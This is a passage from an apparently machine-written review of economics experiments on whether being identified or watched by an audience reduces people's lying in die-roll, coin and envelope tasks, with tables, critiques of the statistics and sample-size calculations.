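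Liars' concern for their image can produce this pattern. No envelope was empty, so every claim of a full euro was false, but the other group members did not know that and could judge a claim only by how plausible it looked. A full euro is what a greedy liar would ask for, so it looks the most suspicious. A liar who asks for 80 or 90 cents instead gives up very little money and looks more believable. Private guilt cannot explain the change, because the lie was the same in both conditions. In the earlier example with six outcomes, an audience also caused some liars to disguise their lies, but it halved the number of liars, while here the number fell by only about a sixth. The small steps between claims may be part of the reason. In Zurich, disguising a lie cost at least a franc, but here it cost as little as 10 cents, so even a weak concern for image could be enough to make someone do it.

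Schitter and colleagues also reasoned that publicity should push people with 30 cents in the envelope towards honesty and people with 70 cents towards smaller lies. A person with 30 cents is due 70, so the only profitable lies are claims of 80, 90 and 100 cents, which all look high. A person with 70 cents is due 30 and can overclaim by 20 or 30 cents while still asking for an amount near the middle of the range. The table leaves out people who claimed less than they were due.

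| Claim | 30 cents, anonymous | 30 cents, public | 70 cents, anonymous | 70 cents, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full euro | 28.7% | 12.2% | 29.5% | 15.4% |
| Too much, but less than a euro | 15.0% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| The correct amount | 45.0% | 57.3% | 48.7% | 48.7% |

The results match the prediction closely, but the evidence is thin because each column has only about 80 people. Schitter and colleagues report a one-sided p of 0.040 for the rise in honest claims among people with 30 cents, while the published percentages give a value nearer 0.06. Their regression found no significant difference in the effect of publicity between the two envelopes, and they call the evidence on this point mixed.

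### A shared pool, shame and guilt

Half of the participants in the public and anonymous conditions also lost money if others in their group overclaimed. The experimenters paid claims from the group's pool of 4 euros and divided the remainder equally among its four members, so overclaiming by 70 cents cost each of the other members 17.5 cents.

Publicity seemed to matter less when people were taking money from a pool shared with those watching, though one might expect the opposite. It reduced the share claiming a full euro from 31% to 11% without the pool, and from 27% to 17% with it. Schitter and colleagues also measured each overclaim as a percentage of the most that the person could have overclaimed. They report that publicity reduced this percentage by about 22 points, but that figure applies to the groups without a pool. The same regression implies a fall of only about 8 points in the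 groups that shared one. The difference between these two effects could be chance, so the safest reading is that the pool did not strengthen the effect of publicity.

Their explanation is that people who share a pool also worry about losing out to others who overclaim. In a questionnaire afterwards, 31 people said they had thought more about being harmed than about harming others, and 52% of them had overclaimed, compared with 36% of the 44 who said they had thought more about harming others. This fits the explanation, but the groups are too small to rule out chance, and people who had just overclaimed had a motive to say they had worried about being harmed.

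Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire that describes everyday situations and asks how likely they would be to react in various ways. It gives each person a score between 11 and 55 for proneness to shame and another for proneness to guilt. People with higher shame scores overclaimed less, by about one percentage point for each point on the scale. Guilt scores were not reliably related to honesty.

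If publicity works because people fear shame, it should have the largest effect on those who are prone to shame. Schitter and colleagues found no sign of this and concluded that people wanted to appear honest but were not driven by anticipated shame. However, their estimate is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion, because the data are consistent with a link between proneness to shame and honesty that is twice as strong in the public conditions, and also with no link there.

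The questionnaire's guilt and shame scores also don't correspond to internal cost and image cost. The psychologists define guilt as a bad feeling about a particular act and shame as a bad feeling about oneself as a whole. People can feel either without an audience, so the shame score may reflect an internal cost of lying. The comparison between public and anonymous claims is much better evidence about image cost than the questionnaire.

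Finally, the experimenters asked participants whether they would prefer anonymity or openness in a similar situation. Most people who had claimed the correct amount preferred openness, and most who had overclaimed preferred anonymity. An insurer that offers a public scheme alongside an anonymous one may therefore attract honest customers and leave the liars to its competitors, without making anyone more honest. *Honesty in Virtual Communication*, a 2024 working paper, also examines whether people use different channels when they lie, using a deception game in which senders choose how to communicate.

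### Standing up in front of an observer

The photographs let an audience recognise the reporter but not the lie, whereas Van de Ven and Villeval let the audience recognise both. They added an observer to the sender-receiver game and ran it with students in Lyon. One option paid the sender €5, the observer €6 and the receiver €15. The other paid the sender €15, the observer €7 and the receiver €4. The sender told the receiver which option paid the receiver more, and the receiver, who knew none of the payments, then chose one. The observer knew the payments and saw the message, so could tell if it was false.

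In the baseline condition, observers did not know which person in the room had sent the message. In the exposure condition, senders stood up one at a time before choosing their message, so each observer could see who their sender was. In the baseline, 45% of the 31 senders lied, compared with 47% of the 36 exposed senders.

The groups were small, as van de Ven and Villeval point out, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points. The data are compatible with a fall in lying of more than 20 points, but they show no sign of one. Among senders who expected the receiver to believe them, and so had the most to gain from a lie, 63% lied in the baseline and 65% lied when exposed.

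In this game, a sender who expects to be disbelieved can also deceive the receiver by telling the truth, and an observer cannot distinguish this from honesty. Van de Ven and Villeval therefore ran a second experiment with ten options, of which only one paid the sender €15. A receiver who disbelieves a true message is then unlikely to pick that option, so telling the truth no longer works as a way to deceive.

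They also varied the observer's interests in the second experiment. In the first experiment, the observer earned an extra euro if the sender got the €15, so observers may have welcomed the lie. One version of the second experiment kept this payoff. In the other, the observer earned €7 if the sender got the €15 and €15 otherwise, so a successful lie cost the observer €8. The senders stood up in both versions, and 84% lied when the observer gained from the lie, compared with 83% when the observer lost.

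This is decent evidence that the observer's money did not matter much, although with about 30 senders in each version, the experiment could have missed a difference of 15 or 20 points. It doesn't show whether exposure mattered, because nobody played the ten-option game anonymously. Senders may have lied more than in the first experiment because of the number of options rather than the audience.

Van de Ven and Villeval offer several reasons why senders might not mind an observer who knows they lied. The lie may have looked justified. An honest sender would get €5 and the receiver €15, while a successful lie would give the sender €15 and the receiver €4. Because the payments are very unequal either way and the receiver never finds out, an observer who knows all this may not blame the sender. Senders may also feel less responsible because the receiver makes the final choice. Or they may dislike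 any observer, even one who does not know who they are, in which case the baseline already contained most of the effect.

Another condition suggests that observers were more inclined to help senders than to judge them. Senders and observers could chat anonymously by computer for three minutes before the sender chose a message, and 42% of senders then lied, about as many as in the baseline. Nobody raised a moral objection in the chats. Most pairs discussed whether the receiver would believe the message, and one pair agreed to tell the truth and keep a good conscience while hoping that the receiver would do the opposite.

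### Disapproval of an avatar

In *On social norms and observability in (dis)honest behavior* (2023), Huber, Litsios and colleagues made sure that the audience had opinions and expressed them. Participants recruited online watched a video of a die roll and reported the number. They earned a £1.50 bonus for reporting a 4 and nothing extra for any other number. The researchers first collected reports from one set of participants and sorted these people into groups of three, in which either all had been honest or all had falsely claimed a 4. Each new participant then joined one of these groups as a team member and saw the three rolls and reports before making their own.

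In the public conditions, the three team members also saw the new participant's roll and report. They rated the person's behaviour from −3 to 3, described it with an adjective, and could revise both after seeing what the other two had written. The new participant knew this before reporting. The researchers expected publicity to make people more honest in front of honest team members and less honest in front of liars, since people want to fit in with whoever is watching.

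People who had seen three liars lied almost 20 percentage points more often than people who had seen three honest reporters, but making the report public had no effect in either case. The analysis covers 783 people, a much larger sample than the one in Lyon, so if about half of them were in the public conditions, a difference of 10 points would probably have shown up.

This study is part of Promann's (2024) dissertation, *Experimental Evidence on Individual and Collective Decision-Making in Ethical Dilemmas*. In their feedback, honest team members judged liars harshly, while those who had lied themselves were much milder. Participants could therefore expect strangers to condemn a lie, but this made no difference to them.

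However, the team saw each participant only as an avatar the participant had chosen. The audience knew that somebody had lied but not who, and the model predicts no effect in that case. Promann also suspects that this digital anonymity explains the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do not mind a bad rating attached only to an avatar, but weak evidence about how they behave when the audience knows who they are.

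The same limitation applies to a much larger experiment about giving instead of lying. Molho (2025), in *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, describes how 7,978 people in 20 countries chose between a selfish and a generous division of money with a stranger. Some could avoid learning how their choice affected the stranger, some knew the effect and chose in private, and others knew the effect and that their choice would appear online for all participants to see. Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, reports that on average 41% chose the generous option when they could stay ignorant and 60% when they had full information. Publicity made a negligible difference, even among people prone to shame, while people prone to guilt responded most to the information. Molho concludes that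 guilt drives generosity around the world and finds little evidence that shame does. However, guilt in this study means distress about harming a stranger, not the internalised norm of honesty, and other participants saw only pseudonyms. Molho accepts that an audience able to track and act on someone's reputation might have a much stronger effect. Regner (2021), in *What's Behind Image*, is consistent with this, finding that people prone to shame gave more when their choice was public and others could identify them.

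### Face to face, by phone or from home

An audience that knows who someone is can still feel more or less close to them. In *The effect of communication channels on dishonest behavior*, Conrads and Lotz (2015) asked 246 people from the student pool at the University of Duisburg-Essen to toss a coin four times in private and paid them one euro for every tails they reported. Each participant reported in one of four ways. In the first three rows of the table, participants sat in a laboratory cabin.

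| How participants reported | Average number of tails | Reported 3 tails | Reported 4 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a research assistant who knocked on the cabin door | 2.85 | 55% | 12% |
| To the assistant by internet phone | 2.89 | 55% | 15% |
| On a web form in the cabin | 2.80 | 47% | 18% |
| On the same web form at home | 2.86 | 42% | 26% |
| If everyone were honest | 2.00 | 25% | 6% |

(The summary table in the paper gives the honest share of four tails as 25%, but four fair coins all land on tails only once in 16 tries.)

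People lied under all four conditions, and the average claim was almost the same in each, but the size of the lies differed. The more distant the channel, the more people claimed all four tails (p = 0.017, one-sided) and the fewer claimed three (p = 0.051, one-sided). The pattern was the same in the photograph experiment, where people who had to show their faces made fewer maximum claims and more moderate ones.

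Conrads and Lotz describe their conditions as increasingly distant and anonymous, but even participants at home were not anonymous in the sense used here, because they gave their bank details to receive the money. The experiment therefore varied how strongly participants felt the presence of an audience more than what the audience could find out. It supports the result of Bašić and Quercia's video calls, where people overreported less when they could see the experimenter. The evidence is weaker, though, because participants knew when they signed up whether the session was at home or in the laboratory, so different kinds of people may have chosen each.

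Women accounted for most of the difference between the two web forms. They claimed four tails much more often at home than in the laboratory, while men did not. Conrads and Lotz found this while exploring the data, not by testing a prediction, and the earlier studies disagree about whether men or women react more strongly to an audience, so the result may not hold up.

They had also hoped to explain why Germans who tossed coins at home for a telephone survey hardly cheated. The telephone itself does not seem to be the reason, since students who reported by phone from a laboratory cabin lied as much on average as those who filled in a form. Students may differ from the general population, or the combination of a phone call and being at home may matter.

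### When an audience makes a difference

The four lying experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the audience could see of the reporter | Could the audience recognise a lie? | Audience's interest | Effect of being more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schitter and colleagues | Photograph | No | None, or a small loss from overclaiming | Half as many full lies, probably more partial ones |
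| Van de Ven and Villeval | The person standing up | Yes | A gain of €1 from a successful lie | None found |
| Huber and colleagues | Avatar | Yes | None | None found |
| Conrads and Lotz | Face, voice or only a form | No | None | Fewer full lies, same average |

Being recognizable seems to matter most. People moderated their lies when the audience could see their faces in a photograph, at the cabin door or, as Bašić and Quercia found, on live video. An audience that saw only avatars had no effect, even though it could see every lie and said what it thought.

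The Lyon experiment doesn't fit, because the observers saw both the face and the lie. But the senders there could only lie or tell the truth, and in the experiments with photographs and with coins, exposure mostly changed the size of people's lies. The share of people who overclaimed at all fell by only 8 points in the photograph experiment. If standing up had reduced lying in Lyon by the same amount, the experiment would almost certainly not have detected it, because it could detect only differences of about 30 points or more.

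A lie was also worth much more in Lyon (up to €10) than in the photograph experiment (at most 70 cents). If people would pay 50 cents to avoid looking dishonest to a fellow student, that would change many claims in Graz and Innsbruck but hardly any messages in Lyon. Van de Ven and Villeval make the related point that the temptation in their game was apparently stronger than the moral cost.

There is less support for the idea that the audience's own gain explains the differences. In Lyon, senders lied just as often when the lie cost the observer money, and in the photograph experiment publicity worked no better when the audience paid for the overclaims. People do seem to lie more when they decide together with others who will share the proceeds. Promann describes another experiment in which 477 groups agreed on a single report by video chat, and groups of five lied more than twice as much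 as pairs. But a larger group is also more likely to include somebody who suggests lying, so the difference may have nothing to do with how the members see each other.

In the same experiment, all-male groups lied the most, and adding a single woman brought lying down to the level of other mixed groups. The women in these groups spoke no more than their share of the time, so they probably did not argue the men out of lying. Promann suggests that the men may have wanted to look more honest in front of a woman, or may have expected her to object and wanted to avoid a long discussion. Either way, what people think their audience would approve of may matter more than what the audience stands to gain.

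The four experiments cannot show how much disapproval matters. In Lyon, the observers who chatted with senders raised no moral objection but did not know their identities, and the observers who could recognise the sender could not comment. The honest team members in the online experiment disapproved strongly but could not recognise anyone. In the photograph experiment, the group members saw the claims and said nothing, so participants had to imagine what they thought. A better test would show participants' faces to the audience and vary whether the audience objects to lying.

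Comparisons between these studies are also uncertain because the places and participants differ. Schitter and colleagues ran the same experiment in two Austrian cities. After controlling for other characteristics, they found that students in Innsbruck overclaimed by about 25 points more than students in Graz. Publicity made a difference of about 22 points on the same measure. The Innsbruck students had taken part in six experiments on average, compared with one for those in Graz.

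## Checking that only the audience has changed

An experimenter who compares an identified group with an anonymous one wants the whole difference in reports to come from the image cost, but other things can change along with the audience. Being watched may make people think harder about their own standards, which adds some guilt, *g*. Identified participants may also fear consequences other than a bad opinion, at a cost of *s*. And anonymous participants may not be quite sure that nobody can trace them, so a remnant of the image cost, *r*, may still hold them back. Anonymity then lowers the total cost of a lie by

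image cost − *r* + *g* + *s*

Concern for an audience looks weaker than it is if participants in the anonymous condition still feel observed, while it looks stronger if being observed also adds guilt or fear. The formula also holds only if the audience thinks badly of liars and the separate deterrents to lying add together.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimated role of image is then | Check |
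|---|---|---|---|
| Participants believe the procedure | Anonymous people suspect a trick, or identified people expect nobody to look | Too small | Ask how likely it is that someone could link a report to a person |
| The anonymity is complete | Payments or small groups give reports away | Too small | Let a colleague try to match reports to names |
| The internal cost is the same in both conditions | Being watched makes people watch themselves, or the groups contain different people | Too large in the first case, wrong in either direction in the second | Raise self-awareness without an observer; assign people at random within sessions |
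| Being identified has no other consequence | People fear sanctions or want to please | Usually too large | Keep the draw private; add an audience that sees the person but not the report |
| The audience disapproves of lying | The audience doesn't care, expects lies or gains from them | Too small, or even negative | Ask the audience what it thinks of each report |
| The costs add up | Guilt and image reinforce or replace each other | Wrong in either direction | Vary the two costs separately and together |

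Research on generosity had the same problem. In *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) point out that earlier studies of anonymity towards the experimenter gave mixed results, and that differences in method made it hard to isolate the effect of anonymity. They made the same change in anonymity in three common games and found no significant effect in any of them.

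### Believing the procedure

Anonymity removes concern for an audience only to the extent that participants believe in it. In the two-outcome example with γ = 4, it raises the share of high reports from about 65% to 70% if participants have no doubts about whether their reports can be traced. Suppose instead that anonymous participants see a 20% chance that somebody will trace their report, and identified participants see only a 70% chance. The share is then 68.9% with anonymity and 66.5% without it, so the experimenter finds about half of the true effect.

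Experimenters can ask participants whether they thought their reports could be traced to them, but people who have just lied have a reason to tell themselves that they were safe, and asking beforehand may make them suspicious. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked newcomers who had only read the instructions which claims looked credible. An experimenter could ask similar newcomers whether reports could be traced, after giving some the identified instructions and others the anonymous ones. If both groups gave similar answers, a null result in the main experiment would be weak evidence about whether participants care how they look to others.

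Some suspicion is justified. The gift cards in the online experiment partly revealed participants' reports. No procedure hides a group's average from the experimenter, so a wish to protect the group's reputation can still be mistaken for private guilt.

### Random assignment

Private guilt can differ between conditions because the participants differ. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi avoided this by splitting every envelope session in half between the two conditions. Sun and Papadokonstantaki could not rule it out in their online study because they ran all the anonymous sessions with a private draw after the identified ones. But when a session is split, participants who must leave their envelope on the desk may wonder why their neighbours are dropping theirs into a box.

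In their laboratory experiment, Bašić and Quercia ran only one condition per session and balanced the conditions within and across days. This protects against differences between dates, but a talkative or irritable group still affects everyone in its session.

### Being watched and watching oneself

Random assignment cannot separate concern for an audience from private guilt if identification itself changes how guilty people feel. In 1972, the psychologists Duval and Wicklund proposed that people who focus on themselves compare their behaviour with their own standards and act more in line with them. Experimenters usually tested this by putting people in front of a mirror, and in one 1979 study the mirror reduced simple transgressions. A camera, a name tag or an observer might have the same effect. If so, some of what looks like concern for an audience is private guilt that the audience has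 triggered.

To separate these two effects, Bašić and Quercia made people more aware of themselves without adding an observer, by showing them a live picture of their own face. The picture should bring out whatever standards a person already has. Bašić and Quercia avoided moral reminders, such as the Ten Commandments in the study by Mazar and colleagues, because a reminder gives everyone a particular standard to apply.

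Their two experiments, with 991 people in total, used the live videos and video calls described above. In the first, 531 students in Bonn rolled a die in an opaque cup and earned one euro less than the number they reported. The videos played in the upper part of the screen throughout the session. Software zoomed in on the participant's face, and the cup was out of the camera's view. Another 154 students were the observers, who could even watch the participant's mouse movements.

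The control group saw a video of a newsreader as a placebo, because a moving face might distract people, and some studies suggest that even a picture of eyes changes behaviour. Everyone could tell that the newsreader was a recording, so this group saw a face that was not watching them. In another experiment with the same recording, the economist Armin Falk found no difference between people who saw it and people who saw no video.

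The second experiment, with 306 people, kept the audience and what it knew the same and changed only whose face the participant saw on a video call. Either the participant's own face filled the screen, with the experimenter's camera off, or the experimenter's face did. The experimenter was about the participants' age, and participants earned half a euro per point.

| Experiment | Face on the participant's screen | Who watched the participant | Participants | Average report |
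|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recorded newsreader | Nobody | 188 | 4.70 |
| 1 | Their own | Nobody | 189 | 4.62 |
| 1 | Another student | That student | 154 | 4.34 |
| 2 | Their own | The experimenter | 155 | 4.40 |
| 2 | The experimenter | The experimenter | 151 | 3.99 |

Honest reports would average 3.5. If observers restrained people only by making them more aware of themselves, participants who saw their own face in the first experiment should have reported lower numbers too. Their average was only 0.08 points below the newsreader group's, while the observed group's was 0.36 points below.

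The contrast between the effects of an observer and of one's own face is weaker than it looks. The published p-value of 0.63 for the own-face effect implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.25, which includes the full observer effect. Comparing the own-face group (4.62) directly with the observed group (4.34) gives a p-value of roughly 0.1. The observer effect is not very secure either, since its p-value rises from 0.038 to 0.059 when Bašić and Quercia control for participants' characteristics.

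The second experiment allows a direct comparison that the first did not. Participants who saw the experimenter overreported by 0.49 points on average, a little more than half the 0.90 points for those who saw themselves. The difference remains when Bašić and Quercia add control variables (p = 0.011) and when they include the 41 people they had excluded, most of whom could not turn on their camera.

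So directing attention to an outside observer restrains people more than directing it to themselves, which counts against self-awareness as the main reason audiences matter. This result doesn't show that *g* is zero. The second experiment has no neutral group, so it is unclear whether the experimenter's face lowered reports, the participant's own face raised them, or both, though the first experiment gives no sign that seeing one's own face raises reports. Participants for whom the experimenter appeared only as the laboratory's initials in a corner of the screen may also have felt that nobody was looking, even though they knew someone was.

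A harder problem is that an observer might change how people see themselves in a way that a mirror does not. Someone may feel guilty about a lie only when they imagine how another person would see it. Bašić and Quercia report how much the newsreader and own-face groups thought about themselves, and the same measure for the observed group would help. A placebo observer, who sees the participant's face but never learns the report, would help even more. This observer could not suspect anyone of lying, so if reports still fell, being looked at would have an effect separate from being judged.

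In the first experiment, the observer joined an experimenter who already knew the reports, and in the second, everyone was identifiable. These comparisons therefore measure the effect of a new or more noticeable audience, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of anonymity. So they cannot show how much of an anonymity effect like the one in the online study comes from concern about image.

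Bašić and Quercia suggest several reasons why self-awareness did not reduce lying. A small lie about a die may hardly threaten anyone's self-image, especially when the only victim is an experimenter. The video may also have been too weak, although similar videos changed other moral behaviour in earlier work. The economist Daniel Sgroi and co-authors took a more direct approach and made people aware of their own past dishonesty. This reduced later dishonesty in tasks that people did alone but increased it in competitive ones. If identifying participants works like that, it could increase or decrease private guilt depending on the task, and so bias the anonymity effect in either direction.

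### Sanctions and the wish to please

Anonymity also removes any practical reason to look honest. An identified participant may worry that the laboratory will stop inviting people who always claim the maximum, or may want the observer to treat them well in future. Keeping the draw private removes most of the first worry, but Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that participants may think a $50 prize is large enough for the experimenters to try to detect lying. At high stakes, the effect of anonymity is therefore more likely to include fear of being caught.

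The observers in Bonn had little opportunity to retaliate. Everybody knew from the start that they would leave the laboratory first, and only one participant had met their observer before. Participants did not know that the observers earned a flat 8 euros, so they had no reason to compare payoffs.

Participants' wish to please the experimenter is harder to exclude. Identified participants who think the experimenter hopes for honesty may report lower results, which makes concern for image look more important than it is. If the instructions hint that the experimenter expects lies, the bias reverses. An experimenter can tell some participants outright which result is expected of them and see whether they comply. Sgroi and co-authors tested for such demand effects.

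### Whether the audience disapproves

In the model, being suspected of a lie always hurts. But participants who care a lot about their image may still lie freely in front of people who don't mind the lie or who gain from it, as the observers in Lyon did. An experimenter who assumes that the observers disapprove would then wrongly conclude that γ is small.

Bašić and Quercia checked this with a separate survey of 100 people near the university library and canteen in Bonn. The respondents read about the die task and judged how likely a person making each possible report was to be a liar. They thought higher reports were more likely to be lies. They were also less willing to trust people with high reports, share a flat with them, buy a car from them or vote for them. Bašić and Quercia did not ask the experiment's participants these questions, because those who had claimed a lot might want to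 believe that nobody thought badly of them.

The survey shows what outsiders think of high reports, but participants may respond to what they expect other people to report. Ostermaier and Uhl (2017), in *Spot on for liars! How public scrutiny influences ethical behavior*, had 130 students in Munich roll a die in separate booths and enter the result, for 2 euros a point. Half knew they would then have to stand up, face the other 12 people in the session and announce their number. Public reports averaged 4.38 and private ones 4.91 (p = 0.027).

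Before rolling, each student guessed the others' average report, with a payment for accuracy. The guesses averaged 4.18 in the public condition and 4.27 in the private one, so students expected some lying in both. Ostermaier and Uhl then sorted people by their answer to the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. The 78 who said yes, whom they call outcome-minded, reported much lower numbers in public than in private, while the other 52, whom they call rule-minded, did not.

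| Group | Average private report | Average public report | Public report minus own guess about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-minded | 5.13 | 4.21 | −0.02 |
| Rule-minded | 4.58 | 4.65 | 0.32 |

Ostermaier and Uhl conclude that outcome-minded people conform in public to what they expect others to report. If so, an audience moves reports towards what seems normal, which may not be the truth. Where everyone expects others to report the maximum, identifying participants might even raise reports.

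The evidence doesn't establish this. An average gap of −0.02 can arise even if few individuals matched their own guess, and fear of looking like a liar would also have lowered public reports. The students knew each other, so some may have been protecting friendships or other dealings outside the laboratory. But asking for expectations in both conditions is an easy check that other experiments could copy.

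An audience may also judge the content of a report, apart from whether it is a lie. Barron, Kajackaite and Saccardo (2025), in *Image Motives Drive Lying Behavior Independent of Financial Incentives*, used tasks that included rating presidents. In one experiment, Democrats' average final score fell from 102 to 96 when the task had a Republican identity frame. A reported die roll has no political meaning, so the die task is better suited to studying whether people want to seem honest.

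### Whether the costs add up

Sun and Papadokonstantaki add the internal cost and the image cost of a lie, as do most models of lying. Suppose instead that the cost is 2 units for someone who feels guilt but has no audience, 2 for someone who has an audience but feels no guilt, and only 3 for someone with both, because a person who already feels bad notices the audience less. Anonymity lowers the cost from 3 to 2, so the experimenter estimates the image cost at 1. If guilt and shame intensify each other and the combined cost is 5, the estimate is 3. The cost for the anonymous group is calculated correctly in both cases, but the division of the total between guilt and image is arbitrary.

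Testing whether private guilt and concern for an audience simply add together requires an experiment that varies anonymity and, separately, something that changes only guilt. Allowing vague reports is not ideal, because it also changes how identified people expect to be seen. Extra practice rolls might be better. Shalvi and colleagues found that people lied more when the instructions called for more rolls, although only the first counted, presumably because a number that came up later is easier to justify to oneself. If extra rolls increased lying a lot among anonymous people but hardly at all among identified people, that would cast doubt on the idea that the two motives simply add.

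### What remains under anonymity

Even if all six assumptions hold, the remaining restraint reflects more than guilt about lying. It also reflects concern for self-image, which this report counts as internal, and other influences that have little to do with honesty.

Some people may take less than they could out of modesty. In the Zurich control without a die, 5 of 34 people took less than the 5 francs they were free to take. Across all 34, people gave up an average of 0.24 francs, compared with 1.58 francs in the double-anonymous die task. If modesty worked the same way in both, it would explain about a seventh of the restraint in the die task. It could also explain why more people reported a 4 than a fair die would predict. Four of the 34 in the control chose 4 francs. If 12% of people in the die task always claimed that amount and everyone else reported a 4 only when they rolled one, 26%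 of reports would be fours. In the double-anonymous group, 24% were.

Both calculations are rough, because with 34 people the true share who take less could be anywhere from 5% to 31%. The instructions also said that the payment would not be the same for everyone, which some may have read as a hint to leave something. The control was not anonymous either, so the five who took less may only have wanted to look modest to the experimenter. A no-die group that used the sealed envelopes would settle this. Sun and Papadokonstantaki note that Abeler and colleagues ruled out the wish to seem ungreedy as an explanation of truth-telling in general, but that wish could still affect a few people.

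Some people also report the number they saw out of habit, because someone asked for it, without considering reporting a different one. Of the 41 newcomers who guessed what others had claimed, 12 expected every payment to be equally common, as if nobody would lie. None of the 19 people who had done the task before expected this.

If honesty were only habit, it should fade with repetition, and some of it does. The number of repeat participants who claimed nothing the second time suggests that at most 27% of them were honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also found that the 25 participants who reported less than 4 francs the second time had earlier given reports that were spread almost evenly, as honest reports would be. This suggests an honest share of at least 35%. The two limits cannot both be right, and the 27% figure depends on just five people. Still, around a third of people apparently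 stay honest after they have had time to think about it.

Some of the honesty that remains under anonymity also comes from suspicion of the procedure, because people can believe that their reports are untraceable and still doubt that the die roll is private. Kajackaite and Gneezy's mind games removed that doubt, and participants claimed the prize 14.7 percentage points more often than in the ordinary cheating games. Those participants were not anonymous, so the figure is only a guide to how much suspicion might remain in an envelope experiment.

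### Paying to look honest

Another way to separate the two motives is to let people reveal them at different moments. Hao and Houser (2011), in *Honest Lies*, gave participants a fair four-sided die and asked them, before they rolled it, to write down how likely each number was. The payment depended on the prediction and on the number they later reported. If *p* is the probability they had given to that number, and Σ*p*² is the sum of the squares of all four probabilities, the payment in dollars was

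12.5 + 25*p* − 12.5 × Σ*p*²

Giving each number 25% earns $15.63 whatever happens, while giving a single number 100% earns $25 if it comes up and nothing otherwise. Participants who knew they would roll in private could therefore put 100% on any number, claim to have rolled it and collect $25. But a prediction of 100% for a fair die makes the plan to lie obvious.

In the control condition, the experimenter checked the roll, so nobody could cheat. Of the 70 participants, 69 assigned no number a probability above 50%, and Hao and Houser took this as the limit for an honest-looking prediction. When people could roll in private, 95% of predictions still stayed within the limit. Yet 71% of those who had favoured some numbers over others in their predictions reported their best-paid outcome, which would have come up only 30% of the time.

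The other main figure, that 44% were intrinsically honest, comes from a statistical model that sorts people into types. In a simple version, a share *h* always tells the truth and everyone else is a maximal liar, who claims the best-paid outcome. Then 0.71 = (1 − *h*) + 0.30*h*, and *h* is 41%. The 44% estimate applies to the 52 people who had not predicted 25% for every number, and it depends on which types the model allows. It falls to 34% if liars go up only one step, and to 28% if the model includes both kinds of liar. Hao and Houser prefer the mixture of truth-tellers and maximal liars, which fits slightly better than the one with one-step liars.

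The abstract of *Honest Lies* overstates what the predictions show when it describes the 95% as willing to pay to preserve an honest appearance, since an honest person who makes a modest prediction pays nothing for appearances. The people who later claimed their best-paid outcome are better evidence, because they had given up about a quarter of the possible profit, around $6, by predicting cautiously. Some of them may not have planned the lie when they made the prediction, although the instructions repeatedly stated that they would roll in private.

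In *Perceptions, Intentions, and Cheating*, Hao and Houser (2013) report that people cheat less when they must reveal a possible intention to cheat before the act rather than after it. Independent evaluators were also more likely to see an act as dishonest when the person could have planned it. In the published version, Hao and Houser (2017) write that announcements promote honesty among people who care about seeing themselves as honest.

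That change of wording matters for the split between image cost and internal cost. Participants handed their predictions to the experimenter, so they may have wanted to look honest to the experimenter, to themselves or to both. Repeating the prediction game with untraceable predictions would separate the two audiences. If people then put 100% on one number, they had been holding back to look honest to the experimenter. The 95% and the 44% also count overlapping groups of people, so they aren't shares of the total restraint.

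## Estimating the two parts and choosing a sample size

The average report in each condition is enough for a rough split between image and internal cost. Call the gap between the highest possible report and the average report the shortfall. It shows how much money people left behind. The part of the restraint that disappears under anonymity is then

image share = (shortfall when identified − shortfall when anonymous) ÷ shortfall when identified

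The table shows this formula applied to the single-number reports from the two private-draw groups in Sun and Papadokonstantaki, and to the envelope sessions in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi.

| | Online study | Envelope study |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible report | 10 | 5 |
| Average report, identified | 7.00 | 3.42 |
| Average report, anonymous | 8.16 | 3.42 |
| Shortfall, identified | 3.00 | 1.58 |
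| Shortfall, anonymous | 1.84 | 1.58 |
| Image share | 39% | 0% |
| Rough 95% range | 7% to 70% | −23% to 23% |

The ranges come from the standard error of the difference between the two averages. Online, it is 0.483 points, so the difference of 1.16 could plausibly be from 0.22 to 2.11. Dividing both ends by 3.00 gives a share of 7% to 70%. The published distribution of envelope reports implies a standard error of 0.184 francs. A negative share would mean that anonymous people left more money behind than identified ones.

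This shortcut treats the identified shortfall as exact, although it is also an estimate. Accounting for its uncertainty changes the online range to roughly 5% to 60% and the envelope range to about −26% to 21%. Neither calculation covers errors that a larger sample would not fix, such as any caused by the different dates of the online sessions.

There is borderline evidence that anonymity mattered more online than in Zurich. The two shares differ by 39 points, with a standard error of about 20, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the true shares were equal. The online effect is statistically significant and the envelope effect is not. The ranges for the two shares overlap from 7% to 23%, but this does not show that the studies agree.

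### Why the share is not γ

In the model, γ, rather than the image share of 39%, measures how much people care about their image. The two can change very differently because the image cost of a report also depends on how many other people lie. The next table uses the two-outcome example, with a prize of 4 and internal costs spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Chance of a high draw | γ | High reports, identified | High reports, anonymous | Image share |
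|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 65.3% | 70% | 14% |
| 50% | 20 | 57.3% | 70% | 30% |
| 10% | 4 | 24.6% | 46% | 28% |

Making people care five times as much about their image has almost the same effect on the share as making the high draw rarer. The share cannot exceed 40% with the fair coin, however large γ becomes, because half of the identified participants would honestly report high even if none of them lied.

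An experimenter who wants γ itself has to add an assumption about internal costs. If they are spread evenly from zero upwards, the two-outcome model gives

γ = prize × (1 − *l*ᵢ/*l*ₐ) ÷ (share of identified high reports that are false)

where *l*ᵢ and *l*ₐ are the lying rates of identified and anonymous people who drew low. In the first row of the table these are 30.6% and 40%, and 23.4% of high reports are false, which returns a γ of 4. With real data all three numbers carry sampling error, and a different spread of internal costs would give a different answer from the same reports. The image share needs no such assumption, but it describes one task with one set of odds.

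### How many participants

Suppose an experimenter expects the fair-coin result, 65.3% high reports when identified and 70% when anonymous, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each condition is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.653 × 0.347) ÷ 0.047² ≈ 1,550

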